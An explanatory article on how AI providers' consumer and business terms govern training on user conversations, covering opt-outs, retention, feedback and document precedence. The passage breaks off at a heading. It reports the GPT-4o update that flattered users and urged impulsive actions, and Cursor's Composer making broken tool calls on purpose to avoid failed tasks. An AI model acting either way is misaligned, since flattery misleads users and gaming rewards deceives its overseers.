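# How consumer and business terms for AI services differ on using customer content to improve models

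## What happens to a conversation, and which documents govern it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their providers' servers, so the provider receives whatever a person types. Over time it collects a very large number of real requests, along with its model's answers and often some sign of whether those answers were good. This material is useful for building the next model because it shows what people ask for and where the current model fails. The provider's contract with the user determines how far it may use the material, within the limits of privacy law.

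Most providers write two such contracts. Consumer terms cover individuals on free and paid personal plans. Business terms cover organisations and developers, usually including those who use the API, which lets a developer's own software send requests to the model. Consumer terms usually let the provider train models on conversations unless the user opts out, while business terms usually forbid it unless the customer opts in. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six US developers, calls this a "two-tiered system". The difference often comes from a single sentence that permits or forbids using content to "develop" or "improve" the services. The effect of that sentence depends on what the provider does with a conversation, what kind of data is involved and which document prevails.

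### From prompt to dataset

Suppose a tenant pastes a letter from her landlord into ChatGPT and asks for a firm reply. Generating the reply does not in itself train the model, because it does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The "memory" feature that lets a chatbot use her name next week does not change the parameters either. The service saves a note and adds it to the model's input in later conversations.

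OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then stores the exchange in her account so she can return to it. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September 2026, OpenAI also looks for fraud, illegal activity and misuse, including by monitoring "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The policy lists this purpose separately from model training, and its opt-out covers only training.

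People read some conversations. King and colleagues found that, in policies dating from May 2025, Google and OpenAI disclosed human review of chats for model training, and Google told users to leave out confidential information. They also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

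If the tenant has not opted out, her exchange may also be considered for a training dataset. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March 2026, the company takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets, though it does not list the steps there. Microsoft was more specific in the policies that the Stanford group read, stating that it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers, and blurred faces in images. King and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering has a limit. Chats carry context, and a person's account of how she caught an illness can reveal more than the name of the illness. A neighbour might recognise the tenant's dispute even with every name removed.

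A provider can use the finished dataset to train the chatbot. For evaluation, it can hold the prompts back as test questions and compare the answers of two versions. It can also train a safety classifier, a separate model that sorts messages into categories and flags, for example, a request for help with a weapon. All of these count as model improvement, but only training the chatbot changes its parameters. A promise not to "train" may therefore allow uses that a promise not to "improve" would rule out.

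### How conversations change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model, starting from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the company shows the model prompts with ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive word of the ideal response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

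The reward signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights affect the result. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. Adding a new signal then reduces the older signals' share of the total.

Something like this happened after OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update added a reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. It said that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had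 kept flattery in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI states as fact that ratings from ChatGPT went into training. It offers the link between those ratings and the flattery only as an "early assessment", with changes to memory and fresher data as other possible contributors. The first claim is enough for reading the contracts, because it means that ordinary users' clicks helped to set the behaviour of a model that the company then released to everyone.

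In the same episode, OpenAI also used data from users to help decide which model to ship, a use that changed no parameters. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The numbers looked good, and the company launched the new version although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

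Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the cycle of collecting user data and releasing an updated model to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train its coding model, Composer, on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' sessions with the current version and converts them into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's parameters, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

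Cursor infers approval or annoyance from what users do next, so they don't have to press a rating button. When the model learns the wrong behavior from the reward, that behavior also ends up in the product. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures.

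### Four kinds of data

Contracts attach different permissions to different kinds of data, so a good deal turns on the label.

Customer content includes both what the user submits, such as a landlord's letter, and what the service returns, such as a draft reply. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer contract in effect since 1 January 2026, uses "Content" for both. OpenAI's US privacy policy uses the same word for what users put in, including their messages to one another, and its definition does not mention the model's answers. A reader who assumes the word means the same in both documents may misjudge what it covers.

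Usage data are records of how someone uses the service, such as the fact that the tenant uploaded a file at nine in the evening from a phone. They can overlap with content. OpenAI's privacy policy lists the types of content a person views or engages with as usage data, which a company can hardly know without examining the content in some way. A US government contract separates the two more strictly. In an addendum to the business agreement that the government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI counts records about accounts and usage as "System Data" only to the extent that they contain no customer content.

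Feedback is what the user tells the provider about the service, such as a thumbs-down with a comment that the draft reply was too meek. Both the consumer terms and the government version of the business terms let OpenAI use feedback without restriction or compensation. The business definition, "any feedback provided by Customer to OpenAI regarding the Services", doesn't specify whether the rated conversation also becomes feedback or remains customer content. If it becomes feedback, OpenAI can use it to improve models, which the same agreement rules out by default for customer content.

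The tenant's exchange would become de-identified data once OpenAI had removed her name and address and cut the link to her account. Under the privacy policy, the company may use such data for research and to improve its services, and it promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. Business customers have more control, because OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum, in effect since 1 January 2026, provides for de-identified processing under US privacy laws to the extent that the customer "permits or instructs" it.

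### Storage is separate from training

A provider can store a conversation for years without training on it. OpenAI, for example, stores ChatGPT's Temporary Chats for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons, but does not train on them. It also stores business content but by default does not train on it. OpenAI's data processing addendum makes the customer responsible for certain settings, such as retention periods and deletion. Its government agreement requires OpenAI to delete all customer content within 30 days of the contract's end, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. OpenAI may also keep content that broke its rules.

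Some providers tie how long they keep chats to whether they use them for training. King and colleagues report that, after a policy change Anthropic announced in August 2025, the company kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years if not. In the policies they read, Google's standard period for Gemini was 18 months, which users could change to three or 36 months. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for three years, separately from the user's account.

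The effects of training can also outlast a stored conversation, because deleting a chat does not reverse the changes that training on it has made to a model's parameters. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal needs and for content OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account for model improvement. A training loop as fast as Cursor's could use a session on the day it takes place, so a short deletion period is not evidence that a provider does not train on conversations.

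### The stack of documents

No single document covers all of this. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index page listed 38 documents in November 2026, including a UK tax strategy and a statement on modern slavery. The following are relevant to a conversation.

| Document | What it does | Standing at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Use | Main contract with individuals | Includes the Service Terms |
| Services Agreement | Main contract with organisations and developers | Includes the order form, the addendum and the Service Terms |
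| Service Terms | Rules for particular products | Part of both contracts |
| Order form | Records what a business buys and any special wording | Part of the business contract |
| Data processing addendum | Rules for personal data that OpenAI processes for a business | Part of the business contract |
| Privacy policy | Describes how the company collects and uses personal data | Outside the consumer contract; does not cover business content |
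| Help pages and settings | Explain the user's choices and put them into effect | Consumer terms link to a help page for the opt-out |

When two documents conflict, the more specific one usually prevails. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, override the main consumer and business contracts. Under one clause, OpenAI's business terms do not apply to its learning site, OpenAI Academy, even when an employee signs in with a company account.

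For business customers, the government agreement ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the agreement itself and finally the general policies. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 used the same order, but a version in effect since 1 January 2026 has replaced it, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026). The data processing addendum is not ranked separately. Since it is part of the agreement, it presumably ranks with it, below the order form. Other providers rank the documents differently. At xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, the enterprise agreement overrides the order form unless the form expressly provides otherwise. A customer who negotiates a stricter ban on training into an order form should check whether the form overrides the agreement.

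For consumers, it matters whether a promise is in the contract itself. OpenAI's Terms of Use are, by their own wording, the entire agreement, and they expressly exclude the privacy policy. Under that wording, a promise that appears only in the privacy policy or on a help page is not a term of the contract. It can still bind the company, because the US Federal Trade Commission can require businesses to follow the data practices they announce. OpenAI grants the opt-out in the Terms of Use but puts the instructions in a help article.

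King and colleagues found the relevant terms similarly scattered across documents at all six companies. They collected 28 documents by starting with each main privacy policy, following its links, and then opening new accounts to find what appeared during sign-up and in the settings. In nearly every case, the secondary pages disclosed practices that the main policy left out. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside the chat window of its Nova assistant.

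Under its developer terms, updated on 17 December 2025, OpenAI applies the terms of the user or workspace whose conversation receives the content when a third-party app feeds a calendar or files into ChatGPT. The same file can therefore fall under consumer terms in one account and business terms in another.

The data processing addendum uses terms from privacy law. In EU law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses the data on the controller's instructions. In California privacy law, a service provider is a company that handles personal information for a business under a contract limiting its use. OpenAI acts as a processor for its business customers, and as a service provider under California law. When it trains on individuals' chats for its own purposes, it decides how to use the data and so fits the definition of a controller, which has heavier legal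 duties. Under the addendum, a customer's selections in the service's configuration tools count as documented instructions, so an administrator who changes a data setting there is instructing the processor.

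## What consumer terms allow by default

Large chatbot providers usually train on content from personal accounts by default, whether or not the user pays. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), a comparison of 13 chatbots by a company that sells a data-removal service, found this pattern at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The providers differ more in what users lose by opting out and in which uses of their content continue afterward.

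All six services in the table use customer content for training until the user opts out, and opting out stops only future use. The wording for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's Terms of Use, and the wording for Claude from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the quoted words come from policies that King and colleagues read in May 2025, and the companies may have reworded them since. The opt-out methods for those three companies' services and for xAI's Grok come from Incogni's 2026 review.

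| Service | Wording and its date | How to opt out | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services" (1 January 2026) | Switch in settings, or a request in the privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude | "including training our models, unless you opt out of training" (8 October 2025) | Switch in settings | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
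| Gemini | "improve our products, services, and machine-learning technologies" (May 2025) | Turning off Gemini Apps Activity, which also ends chat history | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have seen (2025) |
| Copilot | "data from Bing, MSN, Copilot, and interactions with ads on Microsoft" (May 2025) | Switch in settings | Not indefinitely (2025) |
| Meta AI | "information shared on Meta products", as well as chats (May 2025) | A right to object, without instructions | "as long as we need it" (2025) |
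| Grok | Chats and public posts on X, in Incogni's description (2026) | Switch in settings | Incogni gives no period |

The services also differ in which content they may use for training. In December 2026 OpenAI listed prompts, responses, images and files as content it may use, depending on the user's settings. Microsoft's 2025 policy excluded the contents of files uploaded to Copilot, though text pasted from the same files into the chat could have been used. Meta trains on direct conversations with Meta AI but, according to Incogni, claims not to train on group chats to which someone has added the assistant.

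### OpenAI's clause

One sentence in ChatGPT's terms, under the heading "Our use of content", lets OpenAI use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services", comply with the law, enforce its policies and keep the services safe. Running the tenant's letter through the model to produce a reply is part of providing the service, and looking into why a reply failed to load is part of maintaining it. "Develop" and "improve" refer to work on later versions.

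That sentence does not contain the word "train", which first appears in the next paragraph, headed "Opt out". That paragraph is for people who do not want OpenAI to "use your Content to train our models". An opt-out would be pointless if the terms did not already allow training, so they imply the permission without stating it. (Whether "improve" alone would cover training is a question of contract interpretation.) OpenAI states the permission directly on the help page linked from the opt-out paragraph. In the August 2026 version, OpenAI wrote that for individual services "we may use your content to train our models". The company's privacy policy for Korea, in a version dated 1 April 2026, gives training the models behind ChatGPT as an example of improving its services (OpenAI, 2026).

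A user who opts out under the contract withdraws her content from training, but OpenAI keeps the right to use it to develop and improve the services in other ways. Read literally, the contract could let OpenAI use her prompts as test questions for the next model.

Outside the contract, OpenAI describes a broader opt-out. The switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", which covers more than training. On its December 2026 page about consumer data, OpenAI says its staff and contractors may look at content for four reasons: abuse or security incidents, support, legal matters and improving model performance. It says the last reason does not apply to people who have opted out. A user could reasonably think that turning off the switch stops OpenAI from using her content for any model improvement. But the contract, which by its own wording is the entire agreement, promises her only an end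 to training.

OpenAI also warns in the terms that opting out may "limit the ability of our Services to better address your specific use case", but does not explain when this would happen. Memory, the feature that tailors answers to a particular person, has a separate setting. The model learns from so many people that one user opting out of training would hardly change how well it answers her. The warning makes more sense for people in a small specialist field, which might be thinly represented in the training data if they all opted out.

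People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. It lets the company use content for the same four purposes as the general terms, and adds that it can do so anywhere in the world. It also limits the use of feedback to those purposes, while the general terms let OpenAI use feedback without restriction.

### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic may use what a person types and what Claude returns, together called "Materials", to provide, maintain and improve its services and "to develop other products and services, including training our models". At least on paper, this permission is broader than OpenAI's because it expressly includes other products. OpenAI's refers to "our Services", which its consumer terms define as ChatGPT and its other services for individuals.

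The opt-out is in the same sentence and, like OpenAI's, applies only to training. Anthropic then lists two cases in which it "will" train on a person's content even if they have opted out, whereas it says only that it "may" use content in general.

One of them is feedback. If the tenant clicks thumbs-down on a draft, Anthropic stores the related conversation as part of her feedback and may use it however it chooses. OpenAI's business agreement, by contrast, leaves unclear whether feedback includes the rated conversation or only the rating. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company keeps feedback for five years, the same period as for chats whose users allow training. Rating an answer therefore moves an opted-out user's conversation from the shortest retention period to the longest.

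The other case is content flagged for safety review, where the wording is less clear. Anthropic gives three purposes: improving its detection of harmful content, enforcing its rules and advancing its safety research. If those purposes limit the training, Anthropic could use a flagged chat to build a filter for dangerous requests but not to make Claude better at writing letters. If they only explain why Anthropic reviews flagged chats, the clause does not limit what kind of model it may train with them.

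An earlier Anthropic privacy policy supports the narrower reading, as it described the same exception as covering "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". The current clause drops that wording and adds safety research, which is a broad purpose for Anthropic because the same terms describe it as an AI safety and research company.

Anthropic's earlier policy barred training unless the user had agreed to it, with the same exceptions for flagged and reported conversations. Anthropic moved to an opt-out in 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks terms of service, records the change.

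The two exceptions give users different amounts of control. Users can choose whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but not whether Anthropic flags their conversations. The clause does not specify what triggers a flag or whether users will be told about it. A nurse who asks about lethal doses for her work might set off a filter that cannot distinguish her from someone in danger.

Anthropic's summary of its September 2025 policy said it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to", which sounds like opt-in, but its consumer terms allow this use "unless you opt out". The difference seems to have confused Incogni, which says Anthropic was an exception to the industry's default until it updated its privacy policy in July 2026. The consumer terms had contained the opt-out wording since October 2025.

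### What carries on after an opt-out

If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". Suppose the tenant has opted out and pastes her lease, a bank statement and a doctor's letter about the damp into a conversation about her dispute. If she then gives one clumsy paragraph a thumbs-down, the whole conversation becomes available for training, including the doctor's letter. The page of the same title on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, omits this exception.

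The rule has a practical basis, because a company can learn very little from a thumbs-down without at least the answer and the request that led to it. That argument applies to the exchange around the rated answer. It is weaker for the rest of a long conversation, and it does not explain why a click should override a user's refusal without the company first asking the user.

OpenAI has its own exception for security work. Its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support more sensitive tasks, including in cybersecurity. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models even when the training switch is off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions.

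This is easier to foresee than Anthropic's exception for flagged content, because people know when they have joined a special programme. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no exception for flagged chats, but they allow the company to use content to keep its services safe. OpenAI does not specify in the terms whether this includes training a safety classifier on the chats of someone who has opted out. Read literally, the opt-out would forbid it, because a classifier is a model.

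Other uses continue because they have switches of their own:

- Voice mode has a separate control for sharing data for training.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting called "Include environments" for additional context from the user's coding environment. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor a request in the privacy portal changes it.
- For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only to the browser in which they made it.

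On a teenager's account that is linked to a parent's, the parent may control the setting.

### Past conversations

Incogni found that none of the 13 platforms lets users remove their data from a model that has already trained on it. OpenAI says on its August 2026 help page that once a person opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models", but it makes no such commitment about earlier conversations, including those still in the account that it has not yet used for training. Archiving a chat does not change its training status. Anthropic's clause does not distinguish between old and new conversations.

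To keep older chats out of future training, a ChatGPT user would have to delete them as well as opt out. Deletion may come too late, because it does not remove chats that OpenAI has already de-identified, and these may include chats prepared for a training dataset.

### Temporary chats and the price of opting out

A temporary chat keeps one conversation out of training without changing the user's general setting. At OpenAI, it also doesn't appear in the history or create memories, though the user can let it draw on her existing memories and custom instructions. If she saves the conversation, it becomes an ordinary chat under her usual settings. Google had a similar feature in 2025. King and colleagues report that Google stored those chats for three days, compared with up to 30 at OpenAI.

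Temporary chats suit people who do not mind sharing most of what they write but would rather not share some questions, such as those about a rash or a debt. They have to choose a temporary chat before they start, and they lose the record afterwards unless they save it.

Some providers have also tied the general opt-out to the loss of chat history. ChatGPT once had a single setting for chat history and training, so anyone who refused training lost access to past conversations. Beebom, a technology site, wrote that this "feels punitive". OpenAI has since separated the two, so users can now turn off training and keep their history.

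Google still combined chat history and model training in one setting when Incogni reviewed Gemini in 2026. Turning off the setting, called Gemini Apps Activity, also stops Gemini from saving new chats to the history. This matters little to someone who asks the occasional question, but a person who keeps months of drafts and research in her chats loses a main reason for using the product. The link is hardly a technical necessity, since ChatGPT and Claude can store chats without training on them. The setting's name is also an obstacle, because "activity" does not suggest training to anyone who has not read the explanation.

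Incogni sorted all 13 services by how easy it is to opt out. The top tier, for services with a simple switch and no trade-off, included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Pi and Mistral's Vibe. Gemini came next because users who opt out lose their history. Below it were Meta AI, whose policy mentions a right to object but never explains how to use it, and two Chinese services that require a request. One of these, Kimi, asks users to email support and prove their identity. Incogni found no working opt-out from training at Z.ai.

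The tiers measure how hard it is to find and use the opt-out setting, not how much training it prevents. Claude and ChatGPT are both in the top tier, but after a user opts out, Anthropic will still train on flagged conversations, and a single rating in ChatGPT lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation.

### Whether the switch works

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported that the setting that allows training on their chats had come back on by itself. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an unsigned blog post from The AI Downside, describes their discussion on the forum Hacker News on 9 and 10 September. One user had noted the date he turned the setting off and later found it on again. Another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, wrote that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the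 company takes great care over privacy but did not explain the reports.

This evidence is weak because the people who join such a thread are those with something to complain about, and none of them produced a record of the setting over time. The blog found no sign of intent and suggests that some app updates or plan changes may reset the setting. Even an unintentional fault would have lasting effects, because conversations from the period when the setting was on would be eligible for training, and turning it off again would protect only new ones.

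A second dispute that week was about OpenAI's two opt-outs, the switch in the app and the request in the privacy portal. Edoardo Contente, a developer, argued that the design makes it look as though OpenAI can still train on the data of people who use only the switch. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said the two were independent ways to make the same choice. Either is enough, according to OpenAI's documentation as quoted by The AI Downside.

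Sottiaux's answer is correct for ordinary chats, but the two routes have not always covered the same OpenAI products. In March 2026, a portal request also covered Sora, the company's video service, while the switch in ChatGPT did not. Today, neither route affects the Codex setting for full environments.

### The Stanford audit

The most careful study of these policies, by King and colleagues, covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers chose these six because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety and security. By some estimates, the six together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

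The researchers judged the policies against the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strictest of the US state privacy laws, which all six companies have to follow when they serve Californians. The rules under the act require a privacy policy to give "a comprehensive description of a business's online and offline information practices", so the researchers tested whether a reader could find everything essential about the use of chats in the main policy. They turned the act's principles into a list of codes, took a few more from EU law, and added others for practices that neither law mentions by name, such as collecting training data. Team members then coded the 28 documents by hand, and a different member checked the coding of each document. They avoided using language models for this because of the risk of errors.

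The researchers' main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google, Meta and Microsoft also used data from their other products, and the researchers found it hard to distinguish one product's data from another's.

Policies on children varied. Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not check ages. Microsoft accepted them but kept their chats out of training, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they had opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed accounts from the age of 13. Their policies did not distinguish teenagers from adults, so the researchers infer that all three probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

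King and colleagues also criticise the label "Improve the model for everyone", arguing that OpenAI's appeal to the common good makes people feel guilty for refusing. The criticism is fair for the label, which mentions neither chats nor training, but less fair for the explanation beneath it, which in 2025 stated plainly that OpenAI would train on the user's content. The researchers' more general point about defaults does not depend on the label. Most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they cannot see, so the default largely determines how much data a company gets.

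The audit has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers few companies and, except for Anthropic's change of default, describes policies as of May 2025. It also leaves out model cards, the technical documents developers publish with a new model, where a company might describe how it filters its data.

The finding about all six companies has weaker support for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's policy provides no evidence for it, so it relies on a notice in the Nova chat window that interactions "may be reviewed and retained" to improve services, "including AI models". The summary table therefore marks Amazon as "Not Specified", although the text counts it among the six. The text also includes Google among the companies that may train on uploaded images, but a table marks it as not doing so.

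Policies show only what a company reserves the right to do. King and colleagues treat "may train" as "trains" unless the company rules it out. This assumption is sensible for a user deciding what to type, but it doesn't prove that the company trains on that content. There is better evidence for OpenAI, which has described how it used ratings from ChatGPT users to train GPT-4o. The audit offers no comparable confirmation for Amazon or Meta.

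### How clearly companies disclose training

The six companies in the Stanford audit are among the most closely watched in the industry. The AI Trustworthiness Ranking, published in August 2026 by the security news site Cybernews, covers 500 AI companies in 36 countries, including much less prominent ones. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, Cybernews scores each company from 0 to 100, using weighted marks for security, data privacy, organisational transparency and public perception.

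Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You* reports that the researchers read the policies of all 500 companies to give them privacy marks. They judged that 63% did not clearly disclose whether they train on user data, and 65% did not clearly disclose how long they keep it. The 63% consists of 42% whose policies did not mention training on user data and 21% whose explanations were vague, according to Chen (2026) in *63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training, Cybernews Finds*.

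These numbers do not fully support Chen's headline. The ranking assessed companies, not free tools, and a company whose policy does not mention training may not do any. Many small AI firms build on another developer's model and might have nothing to disclose. The figures show that customers of a lesser-known AI company often cannot learn from its privacy policy whether it trains on their content. The large chatbot providers do fairly well by that measure. Incogni rated OpenAI's policy the clearest of the 13 it examined, largely because of OpenAI's extensive FAQ pages.

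King and colleagues judged help pages differently from Incogni, which gave credit for anything that helps a reader who finds it. They found the FAQ pages easier to read than the policies but objected to finding important facts only there. They argue that people should not have to search several pages to learn what happens to their chats, and that companies usually email customers about major changes to a privacy policy but not about changes to a help page. OpenAI's rule on ratings illustrates both views because it appears in plain English on a help page but not in the contract paragraph that grants the opt-out.

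The policies are hard to read. Incogni scored all 13 providers' policies with the Dale-Chall formula, which is based on sentence length and the share of words not on a list of familiar ones. Every policy scored at the level of a college graduate. The formula does not measure how well a document is organised, and legal terms raise the score even where the policy explains them. Still, OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13, and few 13-year-olds read at that level.

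The length of the policies adds to the problem. *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026) covered the reading time in September. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, 20 minutes is 4,800 words. Dense legal text takes longer, and a careful user would need to read more than the privacy policy. King and colleagues had to read six documents to follow OpenAI's practices in 2025.

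## What business terms forbid by default, and the exceptions

Suppose the tenant's landlord uses a letting agency with a ChatGPT Enterprise account. When an employee there pastes the tenant's reply into ChatGPT, OpenAI receives it under a different contract. OpenAI's business agreement, in effect since 1 January 2026, lets it use customer content only as necessary to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI also promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer "explicitly agrees". ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* quotes both sentences from a copy verified on 9 July 2026.

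The list of purposes and the ban overlap, but each covers something the other might miss. OpenAI could try to argue that some training is "necessary" to provide a good service, and the ban rules that out. But the ban covers only improving "the Services", which OpenAI defined in May 2025 as its services for businesses and developers, so on its own it would not stop OpenAI from using the agency's content to improve a consumer product. The list does, because improving a consumer product is not one of the four purposes.

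In the version for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to use customer content "to train any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement. Because this version mentions training explicitly, government customers do not have to argue about whether training counts as improvement.

Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content, and Google Cloud's bar it from doing so without the customer's prior permission or instruction. Because these promises are about training, they leave more room than OpenAI's clause for other uses that improve a product, such as evaluation.

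An agreement's wording can change without its printed date changing. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) records changes of unknown severity to five sentences of OpenAI's agreement on 13 June 2026, yet the copy captured in August still carried the January date. The July quotation comes from the text after the June change, so the ban on using customer content to improve models was still in place.

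### Explicit agreement

A customer can lift the ban. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* directs organisations that want to help improve its models to a setting in the API dashboard. The clause does not limit agreement to that setting and, as ConductAtlas points out, does not specify what counts as explicit agreement. Special wording in an order form or a separate agreement for a pilot project could presumably also count.

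This matters in a large organisation because when an administrator changes a setting, that counts as the customer's instruction, even if someone else negotiated the contract. ConductAtlas advises organisations to check their product settings and supplementary agreements for anything that amounts to consent, and to keep records showing that they never gave it.

A developer who opts in also shares what other people have typed. If the developer runs a diary app, it is OpenAI's customer, and the customer content includes its users' diary entries. The developer promises OpenAI that it has all the rights and permissions it needs to submit them. The current addendum also makes the developer responsible for giving notices and obtaining any consents that privacy law requires. If the developer never told the diarists about training, it may be in breach of its own duties even though OpenAI has the developer's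 agreement.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, data sent to the API since 1 March 2023 "is not used to train or improve OpenAI models" unless the customer opts in. The statement does not cover data sent earlier.

### Feedback

OpenAI may use a business customer's feedback without restriction, but the agreement leaves open whether feedback includes the conversation an employee has rated. There are good arguments that it does not. The agreement defines feedback as something "provided by Customer", meaning the organisation, and has a separate term, "End User", for the people who use the account. An employee who clicks thumbs-down is an end user and may not have the authority to give away the organisation's files. One click also doesn't look much like the customer "explicitly" agreeing to model improvement.

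However, OpenAI can hardly use a rating without the answer it refers to. The company could settle the question with a short clarification. Until it does, the safest course for an organisation is to tell staff not to rate conversations that contain sensitive material.

### Labels and usage data

The ban applies to customer content, so OpenAI has more freedom with information about that content. Under its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI may run "any business data" through automated classifiers and safety tools, including "to better understand how our services are used". OpenAI treats the resulting classifications as metadata that contain none of the business data, according to the wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data* (July 2026).

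In the agency's case, a classifier might label the tenant's letter "housing dispute, drafting, English". OpenAI could combine such labels from many accounts, find that drafting is a common task its model does badly, and work on drafting with data from elsewhere. The agency's text would never enter a training set, but its label would have helped OpenAI decide what to improve.

Whether the agreement allows this is less clear than the privacy page suggests. The labels may be metadata, but the classifier has to process the letter to produce them. The agreement's four permitted purposes for processing include catching abuse but not learning how people use the product, unless that counts as part of providing the service. The privacy page cannot easily add a fifth purpose, because the agreement incorporates only certain named policies, and the May 2025 version did not name that page.

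A label can also be revealing. A rival could find it valuable to know that a company's account was labeled "merger negotiations" in a particular week, even though the label contains none of the company's words. ConductAtlas recommends that customers check whether their data processing addendum covers classification and verify that labels are actually kept separate from content.

OpenAI's addendum for FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services, suggests that OpenAI routinely analyses customer content. In it, OpenAI reserves the right to process customer content outside the United States for "orchestration, indexing, and analytics". The addendum defines "System Data", which includes usage statistics and analytics, as data used to manage and operate the services. That purpose is narrower than improving the services, although a company that operates a service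 will usually learn how to improve it from such statistics.

### Abuse monitoring

By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of API features. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary for certain protective purposes. According to the enterprise privacy page, as ConductAtlas captured it on 26 July 2026, the only people who can access this material are authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and specialised outside contractors.

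According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's enterprise privacy page used to allow the company to keep deleted or unsaved conversations beyond 30 days only for legal reasons. Since 28 May 2026, the page has also allowed this when it is reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or any third party from harm.

The agreement makes a further exception for "Abusive Customer Content", which OpenAI may retain even after the contract ends. The term covers any input or output that breaks the agreement's restrictions, not only malware or threats. The restrictions prohibit, among other things, violating someone else's rights and using output to build a competing model. A photographer's pictures of a flat could qualify if the agency uploads them without permission.

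The exception covers keeping such content and, if OpenAI has suspended or terminated the customer's access, sharing information about it. OpenAI ties this to legal requirements and protection from harm. The exception does not mention training, whereas Anthropic's consumer terms expressly allow training on flagged conversations. OpenAI might still argue that training a safety classifier on abusive business content is necessary to "prevent abuse", one of its four permitted purposes. A customer would answer that a better classifier improves the services, which the ban forbids. The agreement does not rank the two provisions, but the wording that favors the customer is more specific.

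### Beta features

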